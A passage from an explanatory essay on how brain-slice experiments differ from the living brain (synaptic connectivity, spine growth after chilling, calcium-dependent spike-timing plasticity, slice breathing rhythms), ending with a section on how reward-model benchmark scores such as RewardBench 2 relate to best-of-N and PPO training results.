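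Experiments in slices can also predict an effect correctly but mislead researchers about its cause. In slices of hippocampus, bursts of spikes make pyramidal cells less excitable, and researchers had traced this to an increase in a current called I_h, which flows mainly through channels in the dendrites. Morgan, Bourboulou and colleagues looked for the effect in anaesthetised rats (*Kv1.1 contributes to a rapid homeostatic plasticity of intrinsic excitability*, 2019). They stimulated cells with 30 bursts of ten pulses each. Twenty minutes later, these cells fired 29% less in response to the same injected current, while cells that had received no bursts fired 5% less.

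The effect itself transferred, but when Morgan and colleagues blocked I_h with a drug, excitability still fell by 23%, which was not significantly different from the drop without the drug. The effect did weaken when a toxin blocked Kv1.1, a potassium channel found near the start of the axon. Among cells that had fired at least 250 spikes during the bursts, firing fell by 52% without the toxin and 26% with it.

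Anyone who relied on the slice result to prevent this change in a living rat would therefore choose the wrong drug. Steel's comparative process tracing is meant to catch this kind of mistake. But Morgan and colleagues compared their results with other laboratories' slice experiments, so differences in how each laboratory stimulated the cells may explain part of the disagreement.

### Connections between neurons

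In *In Vivo Measurement of Cell-Type-Specific Synaptic Connectivity and Synaptic Transmission*, Pala and Petersen (2015) measured connections between individual neurons in the touch cortex of anaesthetised mice. They put the gene for a light-sensitive channel into a single excitatory neuron. A day later, they made that neuron fire with a one-millisecond flash of blue light while recording from nearby inhibitory neurons. If an inhibitory neuron responded, the two cells were connected.

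Researchers tested two types of inhibitory neuron in living animals, named after the proteins parvalbumin and somatostatin. The excitatory cell connected to 23 of 45 parvalbumin neurons (51%) and 18 of 59 somatostatin neurons (31%). Earlier slice experiments had found 58% for parvalbumin neurons in mice, and 48% for parvalbumin and 29% for somatostatin neurons in rats. In both the living animals and the rat slices, parvalbumin neurons were about 1.7 times as likely as somatostatin neurons to receive a connection.

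The samples are too small to establish that the rates agree as closely as they appear to. For parvalbumin neurons in mice, the 95% confidence interval for the slice rate runs from 15 points below the in vivo rate to 28 points above it. Slice studies also disagree with one another. Some found higher rates for somatostatin neurons, and in layer 4 of rat cortex the order of the two types was reversed.

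A single spike typically raised the voltage by only 0.39 millivolts in parvalbumin neurons, with no response in 27% of trials, and by 0.21 millivolts in somatostatin neurons, with no response in 68%. Cortex under anaesthesia alternates between silent and active periods, and average connection strength did not differ between them. This is some evidence that a synapse in a quiet slice can have a realistic strength, at least for single spikes.

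When the excitatory neuron fired five times at 50 spikes per second in living animals, the fifth response in somatostatin neurons was about nine times the first, and slices show the same kind of growth. In parvalbumin neurons, the fifth response was as large as the first, whereas in slices their responses typically shrink sharply during such a burst. This may be partly because the fluid around a slice usually contains more calcium than the fluid in a living brain. A simulation that used the slice values would give parvalbumin neurons too little excitation during sustained activity, and so underestimate how well they inhibit the cells around them.

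### Correcting for severed axons

The agreement between connection rates is surprising because slicing removes so much of the wiring. *Unveiling the Synaptic Function and Structure Using Paired Recordings*, a review, reports that some pyramidal cells lose up to 90% of their axon in slices 0.3 to 0.4 mm thick, including branches that run to distant parts of the brain. Slicing removes less of the wiring between nearby cells, but *Sparse recurrent excitatory connectivity in the microcircuit*, a study of mouse and human cortex, cites an estimate that it disturbs nearly half of the connectivity the study set out to measure. The loss depends on the thickness of the slice and on the cells' depth below the cut, their shape and the distance between them.

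Experimenters try to limit the damage from slicing before they correct for it. *Electrophysiological classification of human layer 2–3 pyramidal neurons reveals subtype-specific synaptic interactions* describes cutting parallel to the cells' main dendrites, then staining the cells to check whether their axons survived.

The simplest correction divides the measured rate by the fraction of connections that survive:

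true rate = measured rate / surviving fraction

Suppose an experimenter tests 100 pairs of cells in a slice and finds 10 connected. The anatomical simulations mentioned earlier suggest that at least 60% of the contacts between nearby cells survive slicing. If each connection consists of one contact, the true rate could be as high as 10% / 0.6 = 16.7%. The correction also increases the sampling error from about ±6 percentage points to about ±10.

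Many pairs of neurons touch at several places, however, and one surviving contact is enough for the experimenter to detect the connection. If a connection has k contacts and each survives independently with probability f, then

surviving fraction = 1 − (1 − f)^k

With three contacts per connection and f = 0.6, 94% of connections survive and the corrected rate is only 10.7%. But a detected connection keeps 1.9 of its 3 contacts on average, so it would appear to have about 64% of its true strength. In practice, a single cut through an axon can remove all three contacts at once, so the true rate lies between 10.7% and 16.7%.

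For parvalbumin neurons, dividing the 58% slice rate by 0.6 gives 96%, far above the 51% that Pala and Petersen found in vivo. The one-contact arithmetic is evidently wrong for this connection, perhaps because the cells lie close together or touch at many points. Researchers who apply the same correction to every cell type risk replacing an underestimate with a larger overestimate.

Ratios between connection rates in slices are a safer guide to the living brain than the rates themselves. *Determinants of functional synaptic connectivity among amygdala-projecting prefrontal cortical neurons* cites evidence that cutting lowers connection rates by about the same proportion for different types of connection. The fraction of connections that survives then cancels out when researchers take the ratio of two types in the same slices. This is consistent with the similar ratios found in rat slices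 and living mice.

### Synapses that appear during preparation

Cutting removes connections, but chilling and rewarming can add new structures. Most excitatory synapses sit on spines, tiny bumps on the dendrites. Kirov, Petrak and colleagues (2004), in *Dendritic Spines Disappear with Chilling but Proliferate Excessively upon Rewarming*, watched spines on living hippocampal neurons from adult mice. When they cut slices in ordinary ice-cold fluid, the dendrites swelled into beads and lost their spines. Spines reappeared within about five minutes at 32 °C.

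Replacing the salt in the cold fluid with sucrose kept the spines in place but did not prevent the later overgrowth. Two hours after the team moved these slices to warm fluid, the dendrites had 46% more spines than at the start.

To separate the effects of cold and cutting, Kirov and colleagues let slices recover for several hours and then chilled them again. About 38% of the spines vanished. After rewarming, all the lost spines returned to their old positions, and new ones raised the density to 12% above its level before the chilling. Chilling and rewarming can therefore produce extra spines without a fresh cut. The recovered slices had probably gained extra spines already, so the smaller increase doesn't show that the blade caused the rest of the 46%.

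*Warmer preparation of hippocampal slices prevents synapse proliferation* (Bourne, Kirov and colleagues, 2007) compared slices with rat brains preserved by pumping fixative through the blood vessels. The preserved brains had 3.49 spines per micrometre of dendrite. Slices cut in ice-cold fluid had 4.50, and slices cut at room temperature had 3.05, which did not differ significantly from the preserved brains. The comparison used only eight rats, and the two kinds of slice also differed in anaesthetic and time in the dish.

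The extra spines matter for research on memory. An earlier experiment on cold-cut slices found no increase in spines after long-term potentiation (LTP); there were four to five per micrometre whether or not LTP had strengthened the synapses. Bourne and colleagues suggest that the dendrites may already have been near the maximum number of spines they could support, which would have hidden any growth from LTP.

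Temperature has a different effect in the cerebellum, a region involved in coordinating movement. Eguchi, Velicky and colleagues (2020), in *Advantages of Acute Brain Slices Prepared at Physiological Temperature*, found 40% fewer spines in mouse slices immediately after cold cutting than in preserved tissue. After an hour of warming, the number had returned to normal and did not significantly exceed it. Slices cut at body temperature showed no significant loss at any point.

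The cold-cut slices had not fully recovered, but an experimenter who checked only their spines would conclude that they had. The probability that a synapse released a packet of transmitter was 0.10 in those slices and 0.20 in the warm-cut ones. After the hour of recovery, cold-cut slices also had fewer of the calcium channels that trigger release than preserved tissue did. The overall response to stimulation nevertheless did not differ significantly between the two kinds of slice. One possible reason is that the cold-cut endings had about twice as many packets in position per unit of membrane, which would offset the lower chance of releasing each one. In that case, a test of the overall response would have missed both errors.

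Warm cutting avoids several known distortions, but nobody measured the release probability of these synapses in vivo, so the higher value may not be the natural one. Pala and Petersen's results suggest that, for the parvalbumin neurons in touch cortex, release is less likely in vivo than in slices.

Cooling living cortex seems to do less harm. In *Dendritic Spines and Pre-Synaptic Boutons Are Stable Despite Local Deep Hypothermic Challenge*, Xie, Chen and Murphy cooled and rewarmed the brain in place and found that both sides of the synapse kept their structure. They studied the kind of cooling surgeons use, to about 20 °C. This is much milder than an ice bath, so the result fits with the normal spine counts in slices cut at room temperature.

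### Limits of comparing two settings

In these studies, comparing two things in the same slice was usually a better guide to the living brain than either measurement alone. Parvalbumin neurons received more connections than somatostatin neurons in both slices and living animals, and steady current caused more slow adaptation than waves of current. Input resistance, spike width and spine counts were much less reliable as absolute numbers. This would happen if slicing changes many measurements by a similar proportion, which alters their size but not their order. Such comparisons would fail where preparation harms one type of cell more than another, as with the inhibitory neurons that Chan and colleagues lost to their cutting method.

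How cells are selected could also create or hide a difference between slices and living brains. In a slice, experimenters look for cells that survived in good condition, and in a living brain they record from those an electrode can reach. Both groups may be unusual, and comparing their averages can't show how any one cell changed.

Recording from a living animal also disturbs the brain. The mice recorded while awake had a window in the skull and their heads fixed in place, and the other three teams that recorded from living animals used anaesthetics. A slice result that matches recordings from an anaesthetised brain may not hold in one that is awake and learning.

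Slicing changes so many things at once that even a perfect comparison would leave the cause of a difference unclear. Fernandez and colleagues could rule out background activity as the main cause in resting mice only because they added a leak in the slice and silenced that activity in the animal.

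## Slice experiments that restore missing conditions

Researchers can test which of the changes caused by slicing matter by undoing them one at a time. In a restoration experiment, they set one condition, such as the calcium concentration in the bath, to its value in the living animal and repeat the measurement. If the result moves closer to the one in the animal, that condition caused part of the difference. If the result stays the same, the condition had no effect by itself while the other conditions were still wrong. The result can also move further away, as the lowest firing rate did when Fernandez and colleagues added a leak with dynamic clamp, which suggests that two errors had been partly cancelling out. AI researchers can run the same kind of experiment, for example by restoring an internal signal that makes a language model refuse a request.

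The experimenter needs to know only what the condition is in the animal, not how the animal's synapses behave. Many teams have measured calcium and potassium in the brains of living rodents, but watching a single synapse learn there is very hard. Without a measurement of the synapses' behaviour in the animal, though, the experiment shows only what the slice does under a more natural condition.

### Spike timing and the strength of a synapse

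Spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP) is a rule by which the order of two neurons' spikes changes the strength of the synapse between them. If the sending neuron fires a few milliseconds before the receiving neuron, the synapse strengthens. If it fires just after, the synapse weakens. Many neuroscientists regard this rule as a basis for memory, because it strengthens the inputs that could have helped to cause the receiving neuron's spike. Modellers often write it as

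change = A₊ × e^(−Δt/τ₊) if Δt > 0

change = −A₋ × e^(Δt/τ₋) if Δt < 0

where Δt is the time of the receiving neuron's spike minus that of the sending neuron's, A₊ and A₋ are the largest possible changes, and τ₊ and τ₋ set how quickly the effect fades as the gap between the spikes grows. Calcium doesn't appear in the formula.

The slice experiments behind the rule mostly used baths with 2 to 3 millimoles of calcium per litre (mM). Extra calcium makes recordings more stable and prevents spontaneous bursts of firing. In the living rodent hippocampus, the concentration is typically about 1.3 mM. It varies a little with age, sleep and anaesthesia, but stays below 1.8 mM.

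*Synaptic plasticity rules with physiological calcium levels* (Inglebert, Aljadeff and colleagues, 2020) tested the rule at five calcium concentrations in slices of hippocampus. The researchers stimulated the incoming fibres with one electrode and made the receiving cell fire with another, usually 5 to 25 milliseconds before or after. They repeated the pairing about once every three seconds, 100 times with the sending cell first or 150 times with the receiving cell first. The table gives the average response after pairing as a percentage of the response before.

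| Calcium (mM) | Sending cell first | Receiving cell first |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 124% | 68% |
| 2.5 | 147% | 90% |
| 1.8 | 73% | 71% |
| 1.5 | 97% | 95% |
| 1.3 | 100% | 106% |

The classic two-sided rule appeared only at calcium concentrations of 2.5 and 3 mM, which are higher than those in the living hippocampus. At 1.8 mM, the synapse weakened regardless of which cell fired first. At 1.5 and 1.3 mM, neither firing order had a significant effect.

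The result at 1.3 mM is imprecise. With 13 cells and a standard error of 12 points, the 95% confidence interval for the sending-cell-first order runs from about 74% to 126%, so it doesn't exclude strengthening as large as that at 3 mM. The result at 1.5 mM is more precise, with an interval of about 84% to 110%, although it comes from only six cells.

Earlier experiments also point to calcium. In *Calcium and Spike Timing-Dependent Plasticity* (2021), Inglebert and Debanne note that two laboratories got different rules from similar pairings at the same hippocampal synapse. Debanne's laboratory found the classic rule at 3 mM calcium, while the other found only weakening at 2 mM. Calcium concentration was the only obvious difference between the experiments.

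According to the review, the 2020 experiments kept the ratio of calcium to magnesium constant, so magnesium fell along with calcium. Magnesium blocks some of the channels that let calcium into the receiving cell, so having less of it should have made the synapse easier to strengthen. The drop in magnesium is therefore unlikely to explain the loss of strengthening.

### How calcium sets the direction of change

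The receiving side of the synapse has NMDA receptors, a type of glutamate receptor that lets in calcium. An NMDA receptor opens fully only when glutamate has bound to it and a rise in the cell's voltage has pushed out the magnesium that blocks it. If the sending cell fires first, glutamate is already in place when the receiving cell's spike arrives, so more calcium enters than if the receiving cell fires first.

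In the model that Inglebert and colleagues fitted to their data, a large rise in calcium strengthens the synapse, a moderate rise weakens it, and a small rise does nothing. In simplified form,

rate of change = γp × [c > θp] − γd × [c > θd]

In this equation, c is the calcium level inside the receiving side of the synapse, θp and θd are the thresholds for strengthening and weakening, and γp and γd are the speeds of the two processes. Each bracket equals 1 when its condition is true and 0 otherwise. When the sending cell fires first in a pairing, lowering the calcium in the bath lowers the peak of c. Once the peak drops below the higher threshold, θp, the synapse weakens instead of strengthening. If bath calcium falls further, the peak drops below θd too, and the synapse stops changing.

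The team also measured calcium in the spines on the receiving cell's dendrites. At 3 mM, firing the sending cell first produced 2.5 times as much calcium as firing it second. At 1.3 mM it produced only 1.3 times as much, so the calcium level carries little information about which cell fired first, whatever the synapse's thresholds are.

### Firing patterns that bring the rule back

Inglebert and colleagues next tested whether more intense activity could make up for the lower calcium. At 1.8 mM calcium, they paired each stimulus with a burst of spikes in the receiving cell. Two spikes left the synapse at 99% of its original strength, three raised it to 116% and four to 135%. Faster pairing with single spikes also strengthened the synapse, to 138% at five pairings a second and 131% at ten, though three a second left it at 95%.

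At 1.3 mM, pairing ten times a second restored both strengthening, to 129% when the sending cell fired first, and weakening, to 75% when it fired second. Bursts of three spikes restored only weakening, to 61%. When the sending cell fired first, the bursts left the synapse at 88%, which was not a significant change. Inglebert and Debanne's review describes extra spikes as restoring both strengthening and weakening at 1.3 mM, but the 2020 experiments don't support this for strengthening.

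The calcium measurements suggest that the bursts failed because, at 1.3 mM, four spikes produced no more calcium in the spine than one did. At 3 mM, they produced 2.6 times as much as one. The measurements covered only pairings in which the sending cell fired first, so they don't explain how three spikes could cause weakening when the receiving cell fired first.

In the model, faster pairing has a different effect because some calcium is left over from the previous pairing. When both cells fire close together, part of the extra calcium decays slowly, with a time constant of 129 milliseconds. At ten pairings a second, e^(−100/129), or 46%, of this part remains when the next pair arrives. At five a second, 21% remains, at three a second about 8%, and at the original rate of about one every three seconds, almost none. Inglebert and colleagues fitted the model without the data on faster pairing,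 but it still roughly predicted the rate at which weakening turns into strengthening at 1.8 mM. A simpler version that just added up the calcium from the two cells predicted changes even for spikes more than 100 milliseconds apart, but the experiments showed none.

If these results hold in the living hippocampus, most pairs of spikes leave a synapse unchanged. In resting rats, about 80% of firing events in the cells on both sides of this synapse are single spikes and 20% are bursts. If the two cells fire independently, 64% of their coincidences pair two single spikes, the pattern that had no significant effect at 1.3 mM unless it repeated quickly. A network simulation that used the classic formula would then change its synapses far too often. Wang's *A nonlinear shot noise model for calcium-based synaptic plasticity* describes a similar mismatch. In network models with STDP, the places where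 hippocampal neurons fire shift much faster than they do in experiments.

### The same correction at other synapses

Calcium also affects changes in synaptic strength that last less than a second. Gleizes, Perrier and colleagues (2017), in *Prominent facilitation at beta and gamma frequency range*, studied the synapses that carry signals about smell into the piriform cortex of adult mice. They made a bath with 1.1 mM calcium and 3.2 mM potassium, the medians of many published measurements from living rodents. They stimulated the fibres with five pulses at different rates, both in this bath and with calcium raised to 2.2 mM.

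At the natural calcium level of 1.1 mM, the responses grew during rapid stimulation. The growth was greatest between about 15 and 35 pulses a second and still strong at higher rates. At the standard 2.2 mM, growth was weaker and peaked at lower rates, and the fastest stimulation mostly made the responses shrink. Smells produce rhythms in the range that was amplified at 1.1 mM, so an experimenter who used only the standard bath could wrongly conclude that this synapse normally dampens fast signals about smell.

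Gleizes and colleagues could compare the two baths in the same slice. In related tests of response size, they returned the slice to the original bath and kept the data only if the response came back to within 15% of its starting value. This rules out gradual damage as the explanation. The same check is hard to use in experiments on lasting plasticity because the measurement changes the synapse, so each result in Inglebert and colleagues' table comes from different cells.

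The largest reported change in a rule comes from the cerebellum. Its Purkinje cells each receive thousands of weak inputs from parallel fibres and one powerful input from a climbing fibre, which triggers a "complex spike". In the standard theory, the complex spike signals a mistake in a movement and weakens the parallel fibre synapses that were active about a tenth of a second earlier.

Bouvier, Aljadeff and colleagues (2018), in *Cerebellar learning using perturbations*, argue that this can't explain how thousands of cells learn different things from one overall error. They propose that some complex spikes are random trials, which slightly alter a movement. If the movement gets worse, a second complex spike follows about a tenth of a second later, and the synapses active during the trial weaken. If no second spike follows, those synapses strengthen. The two theories predict different rules:

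| Parallel fibre active | Standard rule | Bouvier and colleagues' rule |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | Strengthens, if activity is rapid | No change |
| During a complex spike | Weakens, in early versions | Strengthens |
| 0.1 seconds before a complex spike | Weakens | No change |
| During one complex spike and 0.1 seconds before another | Weakens | Weakens |

Experiments in mouse slices, under conditions that the team designed to match the living brain, supported the new rule. The usual slice conditions may therefore have exaggerated learning in the cerebellum and also given some of its effects the wrong sign. But because the experiments tested a whole set of conditions together, they don't show which one was responsible. They also don't establish that a moving animal uses the rule.

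Simulations can change only calcium. In *A calcium-based plasticity model for predicting long-term potentiation and depression*, Chindemi, Abdellah and colleagues (2022) simulated connections between pyramidal cells in the rat's touch cortex. They fitted the model to slice experiments done at 2 mM of calcium or more, and found that one set of parameters could reproduce the varied results for different types of pyramidal cell. When they lowered calcium to its level in the living brain, 1 to 1.3 mM, the model predicted "qualitatively different" plasticity.

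This extrapolation depends on how the thresholds behave. Chindemi and colleagues assume that each synapse sets its thresholds according to the calcium it receives in normal activity. If so, a synapse normally surrounded by 1.2 mM calcium may have thresholds suited to that level, and would cross them too easily in a 2 mM bath. Its thresholds might also adjust if it spent long enough in the bath. An experimenter would then get different rules from the same slice at different times, and would have to restore the slice's recent history as well as its calcium.

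Other conditions can alter the effect of fast pairing too. *A stochastic model of hippocampal synaptic plasticity* (Rodrigues, Tigaret and colleagues, 2023) describes experiments on slices from adult rats in which single spikes, paired five times a second and 10 milliseconds apart, caused no lasting change. The same rate and delay had strengthened synapses at 1.8 mM in Inglebert and colleagues' slices from young animals. Age is one possible reason for the disagreement, but the adult experiments also blocked inhibition, which Inglebert and colleagues had left intact.

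Rodrigues and colleagues' model reproduced nine slice experiments that differed in animal age, calcium, magnesium, temperature or stimulation. It also predicted that irregular spike timing, which is normal in a living brain, would strongly affect plasticity. *Synaptic Plasticity Is Predicted by Spatiotemporal Firing Rate Patterns* also uses a model but concludes that plasticity does not require precise spike timing and is robust to natural variability. So it is still unclear how much the regular timing of slice protocols distorts their results.

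### Neuromodulators and tests in living animals

Slices also lack most of their normal supply of neuromodulators, and restoring them can change the timing rule as much as calcium does. Inglebert and Debanne describe an experiment in which researchers replayed natural firing patterns from "place cells", neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location, to a slice of hippocampus. The synapses strengthened only when the bath contained carbachol, a drug that mimics the neuromodulator acetylcholine.

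Dopamine, which has a role in learning from reward, can allow pairing to strengthen a synapse over longer delays and with fewer pairings. At the hippocampal synapse that Inglebert and colleagues studied, activating one type of dopamine receptor turned weakening into strengthening. Noradrenaline can strengthen or weaken synapses, depending on the receptor. At synapses onto some inhibitory neurons in visual cortex, one type of receptor promotes strengthening and another causes weakening.

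Inglebert and Debanne suggest that neuromodulators might allow single spikes to change synapses at natural calcium levels, without bursts or rapid pairing. But nearly all slice studies of spike-timing-dependent plasticity used high calcium, so dopamine and noradrenaline may act differently at the natural level of 1.3 mM. To find out, experimenters would have to restore natural calcium and neuromodulators together.

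Tests in living animals, where calcium is at its natural level, have given the classic rule mixed support. The first test, in the tadpole visual system, found both strengthening and weakening, but spontaneous activity easily erased them. In the touch cortex of adult rats, experimenters paired small whisker movements with spikes in a neuron. Weakening was fairly common but faded within 5 to 10 minutes, and strengthening was rare. In cat visual cortex, rapid stimulation paired with bursts of spikes produced robust strengthening.

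This broadly fits the results from slices with natural calcium levels, where strengthening also required bursts or rapid pairing. But it is weak confirmation, because most of these animals were under anaesthesia, which probably suppresses neuromodulators. They were also often older than the animals used for slices, and the capacity for some kinds of plasticity changes with age.

### A breathing rhythm in a slice

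Restoration experiments can also test whether an isolated circuit still produces a whole behaviour. The best-known case is breathing. Nearly three centuries ago, according to the review *Multimodal Breathing Control*, researchers found that an animal could keep breathing without its cerebral hemispheres but not after damage to the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem. In the 1980s Jeffrey Smith, working with Jack Feldman, began removing pieces of brainstem from newborn rats to find which ones were necessary for the breathing rhythm. In 1991 they and their colleagues traced the rhythm to a small region they named the pre-Bötzinger complex. A slice containing this region keeps producing regular bursts of activity without lungs, a blood supply or a connection to the rest of the brain.

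These bursts are slower than normal breathing. In Science News' *Breathtaking Science*, Smith attributes this to the tissue being cooler than the body and having plenty of oxygen. Thin slicing can't be the whole reason, because a newborn rat's entire nervous system also produces slow bursts when researchers keep it in a dish. *Suprapontine Structures Modulate Brainstem and Spinal Networks* reports 0.04 bursts a second for the whole nervous system, or about 2.4 a minute. A rat normally takes roughly 110 breaths a minute, based on the daily total in a 2022 review by Paton, Machado and colleagues, *Advancing respiratory–cardiovascular physiology with the working heart–brainstem preparation over 25 years*.

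To keep the rhythm going, experimenters commonly raise the potassium in the bath to 8 or 9 mM, compared with about 3 mM in brain fluid. The extra potassium raises the voltage of neurons, which makes them easier to excite. This makes the bath less like the brain, but the added excitability may compensate for signals that the cut removed.

Treatments other than potassium can also start the rhythm. Neuromodulators such as substance P can restart it in slices at 3 mM potassium that have fallen silent after several hours. Blocking inhibition can also allow slices to produce bursts at 3 mM. *Activation of respiratory-related bursting in an isolated medullary section from adult bullfrogs* (Saunders and Santin, 2023) reports a similar effect in frogs. Thick sections of brainstem were silent until the receptors for glycine, an inhibitory transmitter, were partly blocked. The resulting bursts had patterns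 like those of the intact network, but were longer and less frequent.

Calcium complicates the choice of potassium concentration because the two ions have opposite effects. Calcium above about 1.2 mM depresses the rhythm, and extra potassium reverses this. A bath with too much of both can therefore keep a slice active. An experimenter who corrected only the potassium might silence the slice and wrongly conclude that the circuit can't produce a rhythm by itself.

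### Normal breathing or gasping

Researchers have disagreed about whether the rhythm in the slice is normal breathing (eupnoea) or gasping, the last-resort pattern that can restart breathing when oxygen runs out. If it is gasping, slice experiments could explain gasping correctly but mislead anyone who applied them to normal breathing.

Lieske, Thoby-Brisson and colleagues (2000), in *Reconfiguration of the neural network controlling multiple breathing patterns*, found that well-oxygenated slices produced two rhythms, one strikingly similar to normal breathing and one similar to sighs. When the slices ran short of oxygen, their activity changed to a pattern like gasping. This change is good evidence against the idea that the slices had been gasping all along. The paper's interpretation is that one network rearranges its activity to produce all three patterns.

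Walter St-John and Julian Paton took a stricter view in *Defining eupnea* (2003). They argue that the word, strictly used, applies only to breathing in an animal without anaesthetic, but they accept that the pattern of individual breaths, including nerve and neuron activity, can survive some experimental changes. The dispute is therefore partly about how much of this pattern a slice must reproduce before its rhythm counts as normal. The review *Respiratory rhythm generation* explains that a mammal's breath has three phases and that the pre-Bötzinger complex generates only the first, breathing in. A definition requiring all three would exclude any slice containing only this region.

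The other part of the dispute is about mechanism, and the evidence comes from a preparation that keeps much more of the animal. Paton's team removes the forebrain of a rat or mouse, so it feels nothing and needs no anaesthetic, and pumps artificial fluid through its arteries. The medulla stays connected to the pons, the part of the brainstem above it, and to many of the nerves and sense organs that control breathing. This preparation breathes in all three phases, as an intact animal does, and begins to gasp when oxygen runs short.

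Paton and colleagues report that some neurons in the pre-Bötzinger complex keep firing in bursts even when drugs block the fast signals between cells. Blocking the persistent sodium current stopped both these bursts and gasping, but normal breathing continued. They conclude that gasping comes from these self-driven neurons, while normal breathing needs circuits that span the pons and medulla. A slice without the pons might therefore show a mechanism that the intact brainstem normally suppresses.

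The two findings don't directly contradict each other. Lieske and colleagues compared the shape of the rhythms, but rhythms with the same shape can have different causes. Paton and colleagues tested a cause, but their preparation also had limits. They kept it at 31 °C and usually gave it extra oxygen, and it has no hormones unless the experimenter adds them. Blocking the persistent sodium current in a well-oxygenated slice is a more direct test. If the slice's rhythm is gasping, the bursts should stop.

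Later work has shown that the pre-Bötzinger complex is important but hasn't settled what it does alone. *Tonic Neuromodulation of the Inspiratory Rhythm Generator*, a review, notes that damaging or inactivating the region in an animal abolishes breathing. Some features of the slice also appear in healthy animals. Del Negro and co-workers (2020) recorded sighs in awake adult mice and in slices from newborns, and found that in both, the gap between a sigh and the breath before it varied more than previously reported.

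So the region is necessary for breathing in the animal and sufficient for some kind of rhythm in a dish. It could still need other regions to produce a normal breath. It may also need the body, since Diekman, Thomas and Wilson (2017) propose that the rhythm arises from the brainstem, the mechanics of breathing and feedback from the body acting together. A slice can't test this because it has no lungs to provide feedback.

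### Slow waves in slices of cortex

During deep sleep and under some anaesthetics, neurons across the cortex switch together between activity and silence less than once a second. Slices of cortex in a standard bath are mostly silent. In 2000 Maria Sanchez-Vives and David McCormick made the bath more like brain fluid, with less calcium and magnesium and slightly more potassium, and reported that slices of ferret cortex began to produce this slow oscillation.

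Here restoration moved every ion towards its natural level and a natural activity appeared, whereas in the breathing slice potassium went well past its natural level. The slices had no thalamus attached, so the cortex can generate the slow oscillation by itself. In a sleeping animal, though, the thalamus may still help to start the active periods or set their timing. Because several ion levels changed together, the experiment doesn't show which of them had been preventing the oscillation.

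### When a behaviour returns for another reason

A successful restoration experiment shows that a condition is enough to bring a behaviour back in that slice, but not that the behaviour disappeared because the condition was missing. Potassium, substance P and a drug that blocks inhibition can each restore a breathing rhythm, and they can't all be the one thing the cut removed. They probably all work by making the neurons more excitable.

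Experimenters can check a slice result by removing the restored condition from the living animal. If adding acetylcholine to a slice allows its synapses to strengthen, and blocking acetylcholine in the animal prevents the same strengthening, the two results support each other. Fernandez and colleagues used this kind of two-way test on background activity, and both results were evidence against it as the main cause. This check is harder for calcium, because changing it throughout a living brain would disturb almost every synapse at once.

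Failure to restore a behaviour is also ambiguous, because missing conditions interact. Inglebert and colleagues' data allow an estimate of one such interaction, using the method described earlier for tools and memory. When the sending cell fired first, going from one spike to three raised the synapse's final strength from 73% to 116% at 1.8 mM, a gain of 43 points. At 1.3 mM the same change lowered it from 100% to 88%, a loss of 12 points. The interaction is therefore 43 − (−12) = 55 points, with a 95% margin of error of roughly ±32 points. A team that tried bursts only at 1.3 mM would have concluded that they don't help to strengthen this synapse, although they do at 1.8 mM.

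Testing every combination of conditions quickly becomes impractical. Two levels each of calcium, potassium, temperature, inhibition, neuromodulators and firing rate make 64 combinations, and testing ten cells for each would require 640 successful recordings. Experimenters can reduce this number by first setting all the known conditions to natural values, then moving each one back to its usual slice value to see how the result changes. This method still leaves out conditions that no bath can supply, such as signals from the lungs or the months of experience that shape an adult animal's synapses.

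## Reward model scores and the results of training

Neuroscientists can restore natural calcium levels in a slice, but they rarely get to watch the same synapse learn in a living animal. Researchers who study reward models, however, can test a model alone, train a policy with an exact copy of it, and measure how good the policy becomes. Several teams have done this with a range of reward models, so we can check whether the ones that score best alone also produce the best policies.

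### How developers fit and test a reward model

Developers fit a reward model to choices between pairs of answers, made by people or by another AI model, using the formula given earlier, which is named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. They adjust the reward model's weights to reduce the average, over all pairs, of

loss = log(1 + e^(r_rejected − r_chosen))

The loss is 0.13 if the chosen answer scores two points higher than the rejected one, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 2.13 if the chosen answer scores two points lower. Because the loss depends only on the gap between the scores, adding five points to every answer to a prompt does not change the loss.

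*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark, or fixed test, of reward models on their own, with 1,865 prompts. Most prompts come with one correct answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model has to score the correct one highest, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The prompts cover factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and following precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u. One safety prompt asks for a guide to building a homemade tattoo gun, and the correct answer is a refusal.

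A sixth part, called Ties, has questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a colour of the rainbow." A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the correct ones.

About 70% of the prompts were unpublished questions from real users, and the team checked that none overlapped with twenty common tests of language models. This makes it less likely that a reward model scores well because its developers trained it on the same questions. The best reward model averaged 84.1% overall but only 66.3% on precise instructions.

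Developers use reward models in two main ways. One is to train a policy, as described earlier. The other is best-of-N sampling, which leaves the language model's weights unchanged. The language model writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and software returns the highest-scoring one.

### One score, two uses

Malik and colleagues tested best-of-N sampling with 113 reward models. They used Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model early in its training to follow instructions, to generate 16 answers to each prompt in seven standard tests, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. They then graded the one answer per prompt that each reward model selected. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and its average result on the seven tests was 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

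Squaring that figure gives 0.76, so the benchmark accounts for about three quarters of the variation in results. Two choices probably raised the correlation. The reward models' scores varied widely, which tends to make a correlation larger than it would be among good reward models alone. The team also chose a fairly weak model to write the answers, because stronger ones got so many of the 16 right that the reward model's choice mattered less.

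The team then trained policies with 17 reward models. Every run started from the same Tulu model, which averaged 54.1 on nine standard tests. The runs all used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that changes the policy in small steps.

| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | Result after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage as the policy, similar prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
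| As above, but with preferences deliberately flipped | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Different lineage | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Same lineage, different prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

The last two columns average different tests, so they show how reward models compare within a column but not which use works better.

Among the nine matched reward models, differences in benchmark score had almost no effect on the trained policies. A reward model that scored 49.8 produced a policy that scored 60.2, and one that scored 68.5 produced a policy that scored 59.8. All nine policies scored close to 60.3, the score of a Tulu model that its developers had trained directly on similar preferences, without a separate reward model. The benchmark was still useful for identifying the reward models that the team had spoiled by flipping the preferences in their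 training data.

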